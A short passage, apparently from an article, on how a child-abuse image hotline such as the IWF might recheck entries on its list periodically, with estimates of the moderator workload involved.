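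Images of child abuse remain illegal however old they are, so automatic expiry would be dangerous. A hotline could instead keep each entry on the list and set a date to recheck it. If the IWF rechecked its 2.9 million entries every five years, it would review about 577,000 a year, slightly more than Concentrix's nine moderators reviewed twice in eight weeks. Nine people working at a third of that speed would need about six months a year. They would have to look at a great many abuse images to find a few mistakes, so a hotline might reasonably recheck only a random sample and the entries where the person's age was in doubt.
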